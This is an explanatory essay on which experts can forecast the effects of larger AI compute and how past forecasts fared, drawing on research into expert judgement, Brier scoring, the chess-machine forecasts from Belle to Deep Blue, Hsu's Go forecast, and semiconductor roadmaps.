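# Which experts can forecast what much larger computing power does for AI, and how their past forecasts fared

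## What is being forecast, and who might know

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It has grown by many factors of ten since the first learning programs of the 1950s, and companies, governments and researchers now base plans on guesses about what the next large increase will do. The people who publish these guesses work in very different fields. Chip designers know how machines get faster. Scaling-law researchers fit formulas that link a model's compute to its errors, neuroscientists estimate how much calculation a brain performs, and professional forecasters put probabilities on many kinds of events, including elections and wars. Other machine-learning researchers, staff of the leading AI laboratories and outside critics of the field also make forecasts. These people often disagree, and deciding whom to believe requires knowing which part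 of the question each of them understands and how well people in that position have forecast before.

### Counting compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A FLOP count is a total amount of computation. A chip's speed is given in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

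To get from chips and days to FLOP, suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip has a rated peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose they reach 40 percent of that peak. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A hundredfold rise, two orders of magnitude, would take the company to 3.5 × 10²⁷. It could get there by buying a hundred times as many chips, or by buying ten times as many, each five times faster, and running them for twice as long. Different people know about each factor. A chip engineer has a view on speed, and a finance director on how many chips the company can pay for.

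All of this is training compute, which a company uses once to produce a model. Inference compute is used each time somebody runs the model. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per parameter (a number adjusted during training) for every token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a thousand-token answer, and the compute used in the training run above could produce about 170 billion such answers. Users can also use more inference compute on a hard question by letting the model write out its working at length before it answers. "More compute" can therefore mean a bigger model, more use of the same model, or more working per question, and a forecast is ambiguous unless it specifies which.

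### Four steps from chips to usefulness

The claim that a hundred times more compute will produce a program that can do an accountant's work contains forecasts about four different things.

| Step | What has to be known | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute there will be | Chip design and manufacture, electricity supply, construction, what investors will pay | Chip and machine engineers, industry analysts, laboratory staff who see the budgets |
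| How training loss responds | Measurements on series of smaller models | Scaling-law researchers |
| Which abilities follow | Test results across many models, how the tests work, perhaps what brains need for the same tasks | Machine-learning researchers, test builders, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists |
| How useful the abilities are | How jobs fit together, costs, law, the habits of firms | Economists, people in the occupations concerned, firms that adopt the systems |

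Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Because it is an average over an enormous amount of text, the loss alone doesn't show what the model can do. A small fall in loss may come from slightly better guesses everywhere, or from a new skill that matters for one token in a thousand, such as the last digit of a sum. Downstream ability is what a model can do on tasks people care about, which is different from how useful it is. A program may fill in tax returns without a mistake and still change little in a country whose law requires a human accountant's signature.

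Professional forecasters are missing from the table because they have no special knowledge of any step. They claim to be good at turning other people's knowledge into probabilities. If they are, that skill is useful here because uncertainty compounds across the steps. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each of the four steps, given that the earlier ones went as expected, should be only 41 percent sure of the whole chain (0.8⁴). An expert on a single step can easily miss this. For example, a chip engineer who is rightly confident about hardware may be just as confident about what the hardware will achieve.

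### Why the effect of compute is hard to isolate

The difference between an older AI model and a newer one doesn't show the effect of compute alone, because methods also improve. Suppose the newer model came three years later and used a hundred times the compute, and in those years researchers found methods that reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, an improvement called algorithmic progress. The newer model is then about as good as one built with the old methods and a thousand times the older model's compute. Anyone who credits the whole gain to the hundredfold rise in compute will expect too much from the next hundredfold rise if methods stand still.

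Companies also collect more text, clean it better, and spend more on everything else, since a firm that can afford more chips can usually afford more researchers. Growth in compute is partly a result of progress, because investors pay for a larger training run when the last one went well. More compute therefore goes to whatever was already improving.

A forecaster who holds methods fixed will make the opposite mistake and underestimate what a hundredfold rise in compute does for a laboratory over several years. Laboratories use extra compute for experiments as well as for bigger models. With a hundred times more of it, researchers can try more ideas, and can try them at sizes large enough to show which ones work. Some algorithmic progress therefore happens only because researchers had enough compute to run the tests.

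"A hundred times more compute" can mean running today's recipe on a hundred times the hardware, or giving the whole field a hundred times the hardware to work with, and people may argue about it without noticing that they mean different things. Scaling-law researchers can test the first, at least at small sizes, but nobody can test the second, because that would require a second AI industry limited to the old amount of hardware for comparison.

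### Conditional and dated forecasts

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds, for example that a model will pass a certain exam if training compute rises a hundredfold. A dated forecast includes a year, for example that a model will pass the exam by 2030. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) draw this distinction in their classification of AI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, and they count "if A, then B" statements as valid predictions.

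Conditional forecasts reveal more than dated ones about who understands compute. A dated forecast combines a belief about how fast compute will grow with a belief about what it will do, and errors in the two can cancel. For example, a forecaster might expect compute to grow tenfold by 2030 and think tenfold is enough for the exam. If compute grows a hundredfold and the exam needs a hundredfold, the date will be right even though both beliefs were wrong. Dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked another group when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, a question Grace and colleagues regard as logically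 similar, and the answer was 122 years.

Nobody can check a conditional forecast if its condition never comes about, and a claim about a trillion times more compute may stay out of reach for the lifetime of the person who makes it. Conditional forecasts can also hide a premise. Armstrong and Sotala describe a family of arguments they label "Moore's law hence AI", after the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip. In these arguments, AI arrives once computers match some property of the brain, such as its operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala object that this works only if no new insight is needed along the way, and that the people making the argument often skip that step. The two researchers think hard work at a steady pace is fairly predictable but insight is not. That seems right, so a compute forecaster has to argue that the remaining work is of the steady kind.

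### When expert judgement deserves trust

Psychologists have studied for decades when experts are reliable, and two schools long disagreed. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition was impressively good. When they compared their views, they expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a person who has had the chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. An experienced commander's sense that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions. A trader's hunch about a share price fails the first, because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

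An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is thin and repetitive. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend ignoring how certain an expert sounds and looking at the environment and the expert's history of learning in it. They were writing about intuitive judgements, which come to mind without calculation, whereas a researcher who extrapolates a fitted curve is calculating. The conditions still apply reasonably well, because a curve is useless where nothing is regular, and a researcher who gets no feedback can't find out that the curve was wrong.

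James Shanteau had reached a similar view by comparing professions in *Competence in experts* (1992). He noticed that researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had studied specialists in static subjects such as physics. Kahneman and Klein report that in his review, astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, accountants and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they are good at some parts of their work and poor at others. An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less reliable at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule.

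The most discouraging evidence comes from politics. Over almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as political stability and economic growth. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) summarises the study. Questions usually offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that the experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They did worse than simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue, and much worse than formal statistical models. They were no more accurate inside their own specialty than outside it. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that popular accounts of the book tend to leave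 out.

Collins passes on an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that hard questions with a few sensible options give experts no credit for ruling out absurdities. The objection has some force for compute, because part of what a chip engineer knows is which futures are physically impossible. Kahneman and Klein attribute the poor forecasts more to the subject than to the experts, and conclude that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. Tetlock's later work shows that people can do better when they have a reason to try. His original study offered no prizes and promised anonymity, whereas in a government-sponsored tournament that began in 2011, his team's best method of combining forecasts did 60 percent better than the plain average of forecasts from untrained people working alone. But most of the tournament's questions looked less than a year ahead,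 according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so the poor verdict on long-range political forecasts still stands.

For AI, the comparison with simple rules matters most. Wherever somebody has measured a trend, an expert has to forecast better than a person who simply extends it. Extending the trend can fail too. According to a discussion of Tetlock's results in the online journal Cato Unbound, even sophisticated models tend to work well and then suddenly fail.

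### The four steps under these conditions

Training loss is probably the easiest of the four steps for an expert to forecast. Armstrong and Sotala summarise the research on expertise in a list of task features that favour good performance, including repetition, available feedback, objective analysis and problems that can be broken into smaller ones. Loss forecasting has all four of these features. A researcher can train a series of small models, predict the loss of the next size up, and check the prediction within days or weeks. Forecasts for much larger models may be less reliable, because researchers get no feedback on a size until someone trains it.

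The supply of compute is a mixed case that illustrates fractionated expertise. In discussing why anyone should expect AI experts to foresee progress, Grace and colleagues point out that long-run progress in computer hardware has been impressively regular, even though single breakthroughs are not. Engineers also learn within a product cycle or two whether a chip met its target. But the number of chips that companies will buy depends on a few boards of directors, investors' moods and governments, so forecasting it is much closer to Tetlock's questions than to an engineer's.

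Forecasters of AI abilities can get feedback, but it is unclear whether abilities improve in a regular way. Researchers can test every new model, and scores on an established test often follow a trend that forecasters can extend. An ability that no model has yet shown has no such trend, and experts may disagree about whether a given test measures the ability at all. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most earlier forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, which has no measure of progress. Machine-learning researchers get plenty of practice in their daily work at guessing whether a change will help the current model, but almost none at guessing what a model a thousand times larger will do.

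Usefulness looks hardest to forecast. It depends on how firms, customers and lawmakers behave, each large technology spreads only once, and the result may not be clear for a decade. Economists know the most about it, but by Kahneman and Klein's conditions even they should be cautious.

The size of the jump makes all four harder. An expert who has seen compute grow by ten orders of magnitude over a career has only ten tenfold increases to learn from, and has never seen a trillionfold jump.

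### Track records and how to score them

General conditions suggest where expertise could exist, but only a track record can show that a particular person or group has it. A track record is a set of forecasts stated in advance, precisely enough to check, and their outcomes. Many famous predictions are too vague to count. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Forecasters who seem to have been wrong can also say that the event almost happened, or that it still will. Many of the experts in Tetlock's study later recalled giving higher probabilities to what came true than they actually had.

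Numbers remove some of this room. The usual measure, the Brier score, comes from meteorology, where people had argued for half a century over how to grade forecasts when *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it. In its common form, the score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. The example below compares two invented forecasters on four invented questions about next year's chips.

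| Did it happen? | Bold forecaster | Squared error | Cautious forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| No | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.204** | | **0.158** |

Both forecasters favored the correct outcome three times out of four. The bold forecaster was nearly perfect on those three but still scores worse, because squaring the errors penalizes one confident miss heavily. Somebody who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Brier's original version adds the error for "yes" and the error for "no", which doubles all these figures. AI Impacts reports that the tournament of 2011 to 2015 used that version. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones.

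A forecaster's score is unreliable if the forecasts being scored were badly chosen, and forecasts about compute are prone to several kinds of bad selection. One is looking only at forecasters who turned out to be right. If 64 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, two of them on average will get all five right, and journalists will interview those two. Another is counting related outcomes as separate forecasts. If someone predicts that larger models will get better at translation, arithmetic, programming and law exams, that looks like four forecasts, but it is closer to one if they all depend on whether larger models keep improving at all.

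Privacy matters most for laboratory insiders, who may well have the best-informed forecasts of their own next model. If they keep those forecasts private until the result is in, outsiders will hear mainly about the ones that came true. Some insider forecasts are really plans, since an executive who predicts a tenfold larger training run may be the person who orders it. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and his unwashed hands gave them the disease. Moore's law was self-fulfilling to a lesser degree because, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention, the semiconductor industry adopted the trend in its official roadmap.

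Checking the outcome also takes judgement. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article that grades the 32 milestones from a survey of AI experts, concedes that deciding when AI first achieved something is hard and subjective.

One comparison of expert and non-expert predictions of human-level AI misclassified some of the experts. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 dated predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts and reported that the two groups were indistinguishable, which would be a strong reason to ignore experts if the groups had been sorted correctly. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Experts who gave an argument were therefore counted as non-experts.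 Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups.

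## Engineers who predicted chess and Go strength from machine speed

The experts in computer chess are easy to identify because the people who built the strongest machines published numerical forecasts under their own names, then entered matches that publicly tested those forecasts. Most of the forecasts relied on the claim that a faster machine plays better by a predictable amount. Speed here means inference compute, which the engineers measured in chess positions examined per second rather than in FLOP.

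### How speed becomes playing strength

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. It lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on. Chess programmers call each layer of the tree, which represents one move by one side, a ply. At the end of each line, a formula called the evaluation function scores the position, mostly by counting pieces. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side always picks its best move, to find the first move that leads to the best result.

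Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, put the number of moves in a typical position at 38, so searching one ply deeper would multiply the work by 38. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this factor to about six. With this method, the program stops examining replies to a move once it finds one that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. A machine therefore needs about six times the speed to search one ply deeper in the same time.

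Extra depth helps because the evaluation function is crude. Suppose a program searches eight plies ahead and finds a line that wins a knight for a pawn. If the opponent can win the knight back on the ninth ply, the program will play for an advantage that doesn't exist. A program that searches nine plies won't make this mistake.

The standard measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is higher than another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

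1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, 200 points gives 76 percent and 400 points gives 91 percent. Only differences between ratings mean anything, and nobody can measure a difference unless the weaker player sometimes scores. When Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran the old program Rebel 6 against the modern program Stockfish, Rebel lost all 1,000 games. That showed the gap was large but not how large.

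Engineers often valued an extra ply at 200 points. Since each extra ply requires six times the speed, doubling the speed adds about 0.39 of a ply, or 77 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 257 points. The rating therefore follows a straight line when plotted against speed on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts that extend this line depend on it staying straight at higher speeds.

### Belle plays against itself

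Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Belle*, it ran a brute-force search on special-purpose hardware and won the world computer championship in 1980. To measure how much search depth alone improved play, Thompson had Belle play against itself. Both sides used the same program and differed only in how many plies they searched, so better chess knowledge couldn't explain a win.

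*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes the two experiments that Thompson published in the early 1980s. In the first, versions of Belle that searched three to eight plies each played 20 games against the version one ply deeper. The deeper version gained an average of 246 rating points per ply, with no sign of a slowdown. In the second, Condon and Thompson matched every version from four to nine plies against every other, also for 20 games each. The average gain was 217 points per ply, and it seemed to shrink a little from about six plies onwards. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the gain was around 200 points per ply for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000 and smaller above that. The best programs of 1980 were rated about 2,000, so forecasts of stronger programs fell in the range where gains were smaller.

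Thompson recalled in 2005 that he had expected the curve to level off eventually but couldn't tell where. He had roughly calculated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would compete for the world title, though it might not win. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, typically searched 12 plies. Thompson's recollection came after the match, so it is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, but his estimate follows from the Belle results.

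Twenty games are very few for measuring this gain. In one match of the first experiment, the five-ply version scored 14.5 points out of 20 against the four-ply version. That score is compatible with a true advantage of between about 20 and 425 rating points, by the formula Heinz uses for statistical error. Heinz concluded that neither Belle experiment, nor any similar one by other teams up to 1997, had measured the gain reliably, and that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

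He then played 14,650 such games with the commercial program Fritz 6. Searching six plies instead of five was worth 159 points, but searching twelve instead of eleven was worth only 84. The deeper side lost about 11 percent of its games throughout, but its wins fell from 56 to 36 percent as draws became more common. So the slowdown that Condon and Thompson had seen signs of was real, at least for Fritz, and extending the straight line from 1980 would overestimate the gains from deeper search.

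### The forecast of 1990

Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University started Deep Thought. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed a chip that generated chess moves, and Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk joined him to build a machine around it. By 1990 it examined 750,000 positions per second and performed at a grandmaster-level rating above 2,600. By then, three of the four had moved to IBM and were designing a successor.

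Hsu and colleagues described their plan for a faster chess machine in *Scientific American* in October 1990. A new chip would examine at least three million positions per second, and 1,000 of these chips working together would examine more than a billion. The machine would search 14 or 15 plies ahead in most positions. If the observed relation between speed and strength held, it would play at a rating of 3,400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record rating.

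Going from 750,000 to a billion positions per second is a speedup of about 1,330 times, enough for almost exactly four more plies if each requires six times the speed. At 200 points per ply, that gives the 800 points. The forecast extended the old rule of thumb by four plies, beyond where Belle's gains had seemed to shrink.

The four engineers' figure of 3,400 depended on the relation between speed and strength continuing to hold. They expected speed alone to produce only a serious challenge to the champion, and thought victory, "perhaps as soon as 1992", would also require other improvements. They admitted that their evaluation function was still worse than those of the best commercial programs. They also reported that an experimental version searching more than two million positions per second had lost two games to Kasparov quite easily in October 1989.

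Kasparov disagreed with the forecast. He said that a machine searching a billion positions per second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the best players could prepare to exploit a machine's particular weaknesses. This objection is serious because a rating averages results over many opponents, while a world champion can study one. But Kasparov had forecast badly before. In January 1988 he said that no computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

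### Deep Blue's two matches

The successor, Deep Blue, met Kasparov in 1996 and lost by 4 points to 2. HackerNoon's *Machines that play deep blue* gives its speed in that match as 50 to 100 million positions per second. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch by 3.5 to 2.5. *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu's later article in IEEE Spectrum, gives that version's sustained speed as 200 million positions per second. Its 480 chess chips could in theory exceed a billion, but they lost time communicating and dividing the work.

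| | Forecast of 1990 | Deep Blue in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | More than 1 billion | 200 million |
| Depth in most positions | 14 or 15 plies | About 12 plies |
| Victory over the champion | Perhaps as soon as 1992 | May 1997 |
| Rating | 3,400 | Roughly 2,960, from six games |

The rating in the last row is calculated from the match score. Kasparov's rating was about 2,900 by Hsu and colleagues' figures, and a player who scores 3.5 out of 6 has performed about 60 points above the opponent. Deep Blue was 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, which is about eight doublings, and its rating was some 360 points higher. It therefore gained 45 points per doubling, while the forecast assumed 77. The 1996 match result implies a gain of 25 to 30 points per doubling.

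Six games are too few to measure a rating precisely. By Heinz's formula, the 1997 gain was between 27 and 65 points per doubling, within one standard error. Still, at the 1990 slope of 77 points per doubling, Deep Blue would have been 320 points stronger than Kasparov and expected to score about 5 points out of 6. That slope was probably too steep, especially as the 45 points include everything the team gained from better software and chess knowledge.

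Hsu makes a similar judgement in *Cracking Go*. He had wondered whether playing strength would keep rising almost linearly with search depth up to world-champion level, and he says this turned out to be "partly true". Deeper search kept helping, but the team also gained rating points by improving the evaluation function and searching more selectively.

The forecast held despite this error because it had a large margin. The planned machine needed to gain 300 points over Deep Thought to match Kasparov. Searching a billion positions per second meant more than ten doublings of Deep Thought's speed, so 29 points per doubling would have been enough. Predicting that the machine could beat the world champion was therefore much safer than predicting that it would reach a rating of 3,400.

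The date was wrong mainly because the machine arrived late. Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, show that work on the new chip was not in full swing until 1992 and that the first chips appeared in 1995. The engineers were about right on what a fast machine could do, but they finished building one five years later than they had predicted. They still did much better than Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, when it actually took forty. Simon had no measurements of how playing strength increased with speed, because no program could yet play well enough to provide them.

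### How much of the gain came from hardware

Chess programs improved over the same decades as the computers that ran them, so a graph of rating against speed combines the effects of both. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected ratings and speeds for programs from 1957 to 2019. (Neil Thompson is not the Thompson who built Belle.) They found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling, and that differences in compute accounted for 88 percent of the variation in rating.

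The second figure leaves only 12 percent for better algorithms and everything else, which is hard to believe. A statistical fit of this kind attributes to compute the gains from anything that improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields run experiments which prove that compute causes improvement. Those experiments show that speed helps, but not how much of the total improvement came from it.

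Grace found a similar problem in an older estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn, two specialists in computer chess. They had calculated that the best programs gained 200 rating points for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace points out that this would require almost no progress in software over those eleven years. She estimates that chess programs gained around 50 points per year for four decades and that roughly half of this came from hardware, though she calls the estimates very noisy.

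A cleaner method is to run old and new programs on the same hardware. Hippke compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Between those years, good home processors became about eight times as fast at running the program. With eight times the compute, the old version gained 189 points, or 63 per doubling, and it needed 32 times the compute to match the new one. Stockfish's developers, who test new versions against old ones, put the total gain at 631 points, while a public rating list that includes many different programs put it at 379. Hardware therefore accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the gain, depending on which total one uses. Hippke ran these tests only at fast time limits, and the shares may differ in slower games.

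The difference between 631 and 379 also matters for the Belle results, because games between two versions of the same program exaggerate the difference in their strength. Ken Thompson's figure of 200-odd points per ply may therefore have been too high for games against other opponents.

Hippke's earlier *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program. The slowest was a desktop machine with a 486 processor, on sale in 1994, three years before Deep Blue won with 480 special chips. Hippke estimates that modern algorithms are worth two to three orders of magnitude of compute in chess. The experiment gave the slow machine as much memory as a fast one, which somewhat overstates its strength, but this is unlikely to account for a factor of 100.

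| Evidence | Rating points per doubling of speed |
|---|---|
| Belle, second experiment (217 per ply) | 84 |
| Forecast of 1990 | 77 |
| Deep Blue team's planning figure, as Thompson and colleagues quote it | 60 |
| Deep Thought to Deep Blue in 1997, with software gains | About 45 |
| Thompson and colleagues, programs of 1957 to 2019 | 73 |
| Stockfish of 2013 with eight times the compute | 63 |

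Most of these figures lie between 60 and 85, which is close agreement for measurements made decades apart on different machines. But Heinz showed that returns fall within a single program as it searches deeper, so the figures are not constants. Newer programs use extra speed better, which can hide this decline. An engineer who extended the trend in each year's best programs was in effect forecasting hardware and software together.

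### Hsu's forecast for Go

After Deep Blue's win, sceptics pointed to Go, in which two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times in 1997 that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at it. Ten years later the best programs still lost to good human players. But in October 2007 Hsu, by then at Microsoft Research Asia, forecast in *Cracking Go* that the brute-force method that had worked in chess could produce a machine of world-champion strength within ten years.

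He saw two obstacles. A Go player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, so the search tree grows much faster than in chess. Positions are also harder to evaluate, because a program can't count stones without knowing which of them the opponent can capture. Working out whether a single group can be captured may take a search of 1,000 to a million positions, and a typical board has more than ten such groups, which affect one another.

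For the first obstacle, Hsu proposed another kind of pruning. The program tries letting a player pass, and if that player still stands well after the opponent has moved twice in a row, it drops the line. Together with alpha-beta pruning, this cuts the growth per ply to about the fourth root of the number of moves, which for 200 moves is a little under four. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could then look 12 plies ahead in Go, though without evaluating the final positions properly. For the second obstacle, he proposed storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until something nearby changed. He thought this might limit each evaluation to a million positions at most.

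The machine therefore had to be up to a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Hsu estimated that one modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, that 480 copies of the chip would multiply the speed by at least another 100, and that ten years of progress in chip manufacture would multiply it by 100 again. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions per second, about 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough.

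Hsu's argument about Go resembles the chess forecast but has much less evidence behind it. When Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1990, people had already measured how a brute-force chess program improved as it searched deeper. Nobody had comparable measurements for Go, so Hsu applied the conclusion from chess by assuming that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players. Only the hardware part of his argument rested on a long measured trend, and his students had not yet tested the proposed pruning and stored fights.

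By his own account, the leading Go programmers belittled brute force, and they were right about this. Progress came from Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising continuations instead of examining them all. Before AlphaGo, Communications of the ACM called it the most likely path to victory in Go and called classic alpha-beta search far too slow. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, combined this search with neural networks trained to suggest moves and judge positions. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in 2016. Google Research's *AlphaGo* says that traditional brute-force methods "don't have a chance" in Go, and that experts had expected a victory over a top professional to be at least ten years away.

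Hsu's dated forecast came true with more than a year to spare and was better than the other experts' forecasts. His conditional forecast, that a brute-force machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue would beat the best players, remains untested because nobody built the machine. A company that had followed his advice might still not have had a winning machine in 2017, so the correct date is weak evidence that Hsu understood what compute would do in Go.

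He deserves some credit on two other points. He identified evaluation as one of the two central problems, and AlphaGo addressed it by learning to judge positions. He also correctly expected a winning machine to need far more compute than Deep Blue. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much in its match against Lee Sedol, based on a crude count of processors that excludes the compute DeepMind used to train the networks.

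Thompson and colleagues find that Go programs since 1990 gained 246 points for each tenfold increase in compute, almost the same as in chess. But compute explains only 49 percent of the variation in the Go programs' ratings, and changes in method probably account for much of the rest. Go programmers could also measure the value of speed once they had Monte Carlo programs to test. In the experiments that Grace reviews, each doubling added around 100 points, though the gain shrank as the programs got stronger.

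### Why chess suited this kind of forecast

Chess ratings let the engineers measure their machine and its target on the same scale. They knew Deep Thought's rating and Kasparov's, so they knew how many points the machine had to gain. Having a single number also left little room for argument about whether the machine had improved.

The engineers also knew that speed helped because a deeper search catches mistakes that a shallower one misses. This gave them reason to expect, as Ken Thompson did, that the trend would continue beyond the machines they had tested but weaken, since a program that already catches most of the important mistakes gains less from searching further.

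Engineers could test the effect of speed without building anything, by restricting a machine they already had. They could limit Belle to four plies, for example, and play it against the five-ply version. This is close to the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled judgement. But the engineers could not simulate a faster machine at tournament speed, so their tests covered only the range they had already reached. Belle's experiments stopped at nine plies and Deep Blue searched about twelve, a difference of roughly 200 times in speed if each extra ply requires six times as much. Deep Blue was faster than Deep Thought by a similar factor. The successful chess forecasts therefore reached a little over two orders of magnitude beyond the evidence, and the gain per doubling of speed had probably already fallen by then.

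## Forecasts of how fast computing power would grow

Hsu's team could predict the speed of its chess machine because the team was designing it. To predict how much compute AI developers will have, a forecaster needs three quantities that change at different rates: chip performance in FLOP/s, the price per FLOP, and the size of the largest training run, which also depends on how much a company is willing to spend.

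Different measures of growth in computing power are easy to confuse, and a correct forecast of one can mislead someone who needs another. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser 2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 with its V100 of 2017. The A100 performed at least 19 percent more operations per second, but it cost more to rent, so a dollar bought only 5 percent more operations. Nvidia's newest chips nevertheless trained models two to three times as fast as those of 2017, because they worked with less precise numbers, which AI models tolerate.

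### Moore's law and the industry's roadmaps

Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40 percent a year. According to Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), engineers soon applied the rule more widely because smaller transistors were also faster, used less power and made each calculation cheaper. Computing speed could therefore double every 18 months.

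From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps of the progress it expected, so that suppliers would know what equipment to develop and when. The 1994 roadmap forecast that the smallest features on a chip would shrink to 0.7 times their length every three years, which halves the area of a transistor and lets twice as many fit on the same chip. Kahng (2002), in slides on a later roadmap, showed that the shrink had actually taken two years. Over six years, the industry therefore got three doublings instead of two, and twice the density its experts had planned for.

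They made the opposite mistake about clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. As transistors shrank, engineers lowered their voltage, which let chips run faster without getting hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out the rules for this in 1974, and warned in the same paper that the current leaking through a switched-off transistor would not shrink with everything else. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors judged that leakage would not be much of a problem until 2004. Their forecast was accurate, since clock speeds stalled at about that time.

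The roadmap was slower to adjust. Its 2005 edition still projected that clock speed would rise by about 17 percent a year until 2022, and the rate was not cut until the 2007 edition, which lowered it to about 8 percent. Even the lower rate was far too high, since the 2007 edition started from 4.7 GHz and the fastest desktop processors of 2022 ran at less than 6 GHz. However, the roadmap called these numbers targets and marked the ones that nobody yet knew how to reach.

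### Predicting the end of Moore's law

Engineers have also announced many limits that the industry then got past. In 1999 the roadmap warned of a "red brick wall" that might block further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 it warned that the industry could hit the wall as early as 2003. A major worry was the insulating layer inside each transistor, which was becoming so thin that current leaked through it. The roadmap projected that chipmakers would need a new insulating material by around 2005. Intel began selling chips with such a material in 2007, and transistors continued to shrink.

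*The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) also concluded that most known techniques would be at or near their limits in 10 to 15 years, and it recommended research into replacements for the flat transistor. Manufacturers moved to transistors with raised fins in the 2010s, so the forecast was right about the old design's limits and the need for a new one. It would have been wrong to read the passage as a forecast that chips would stop improving, because they continued to improve with the new design.

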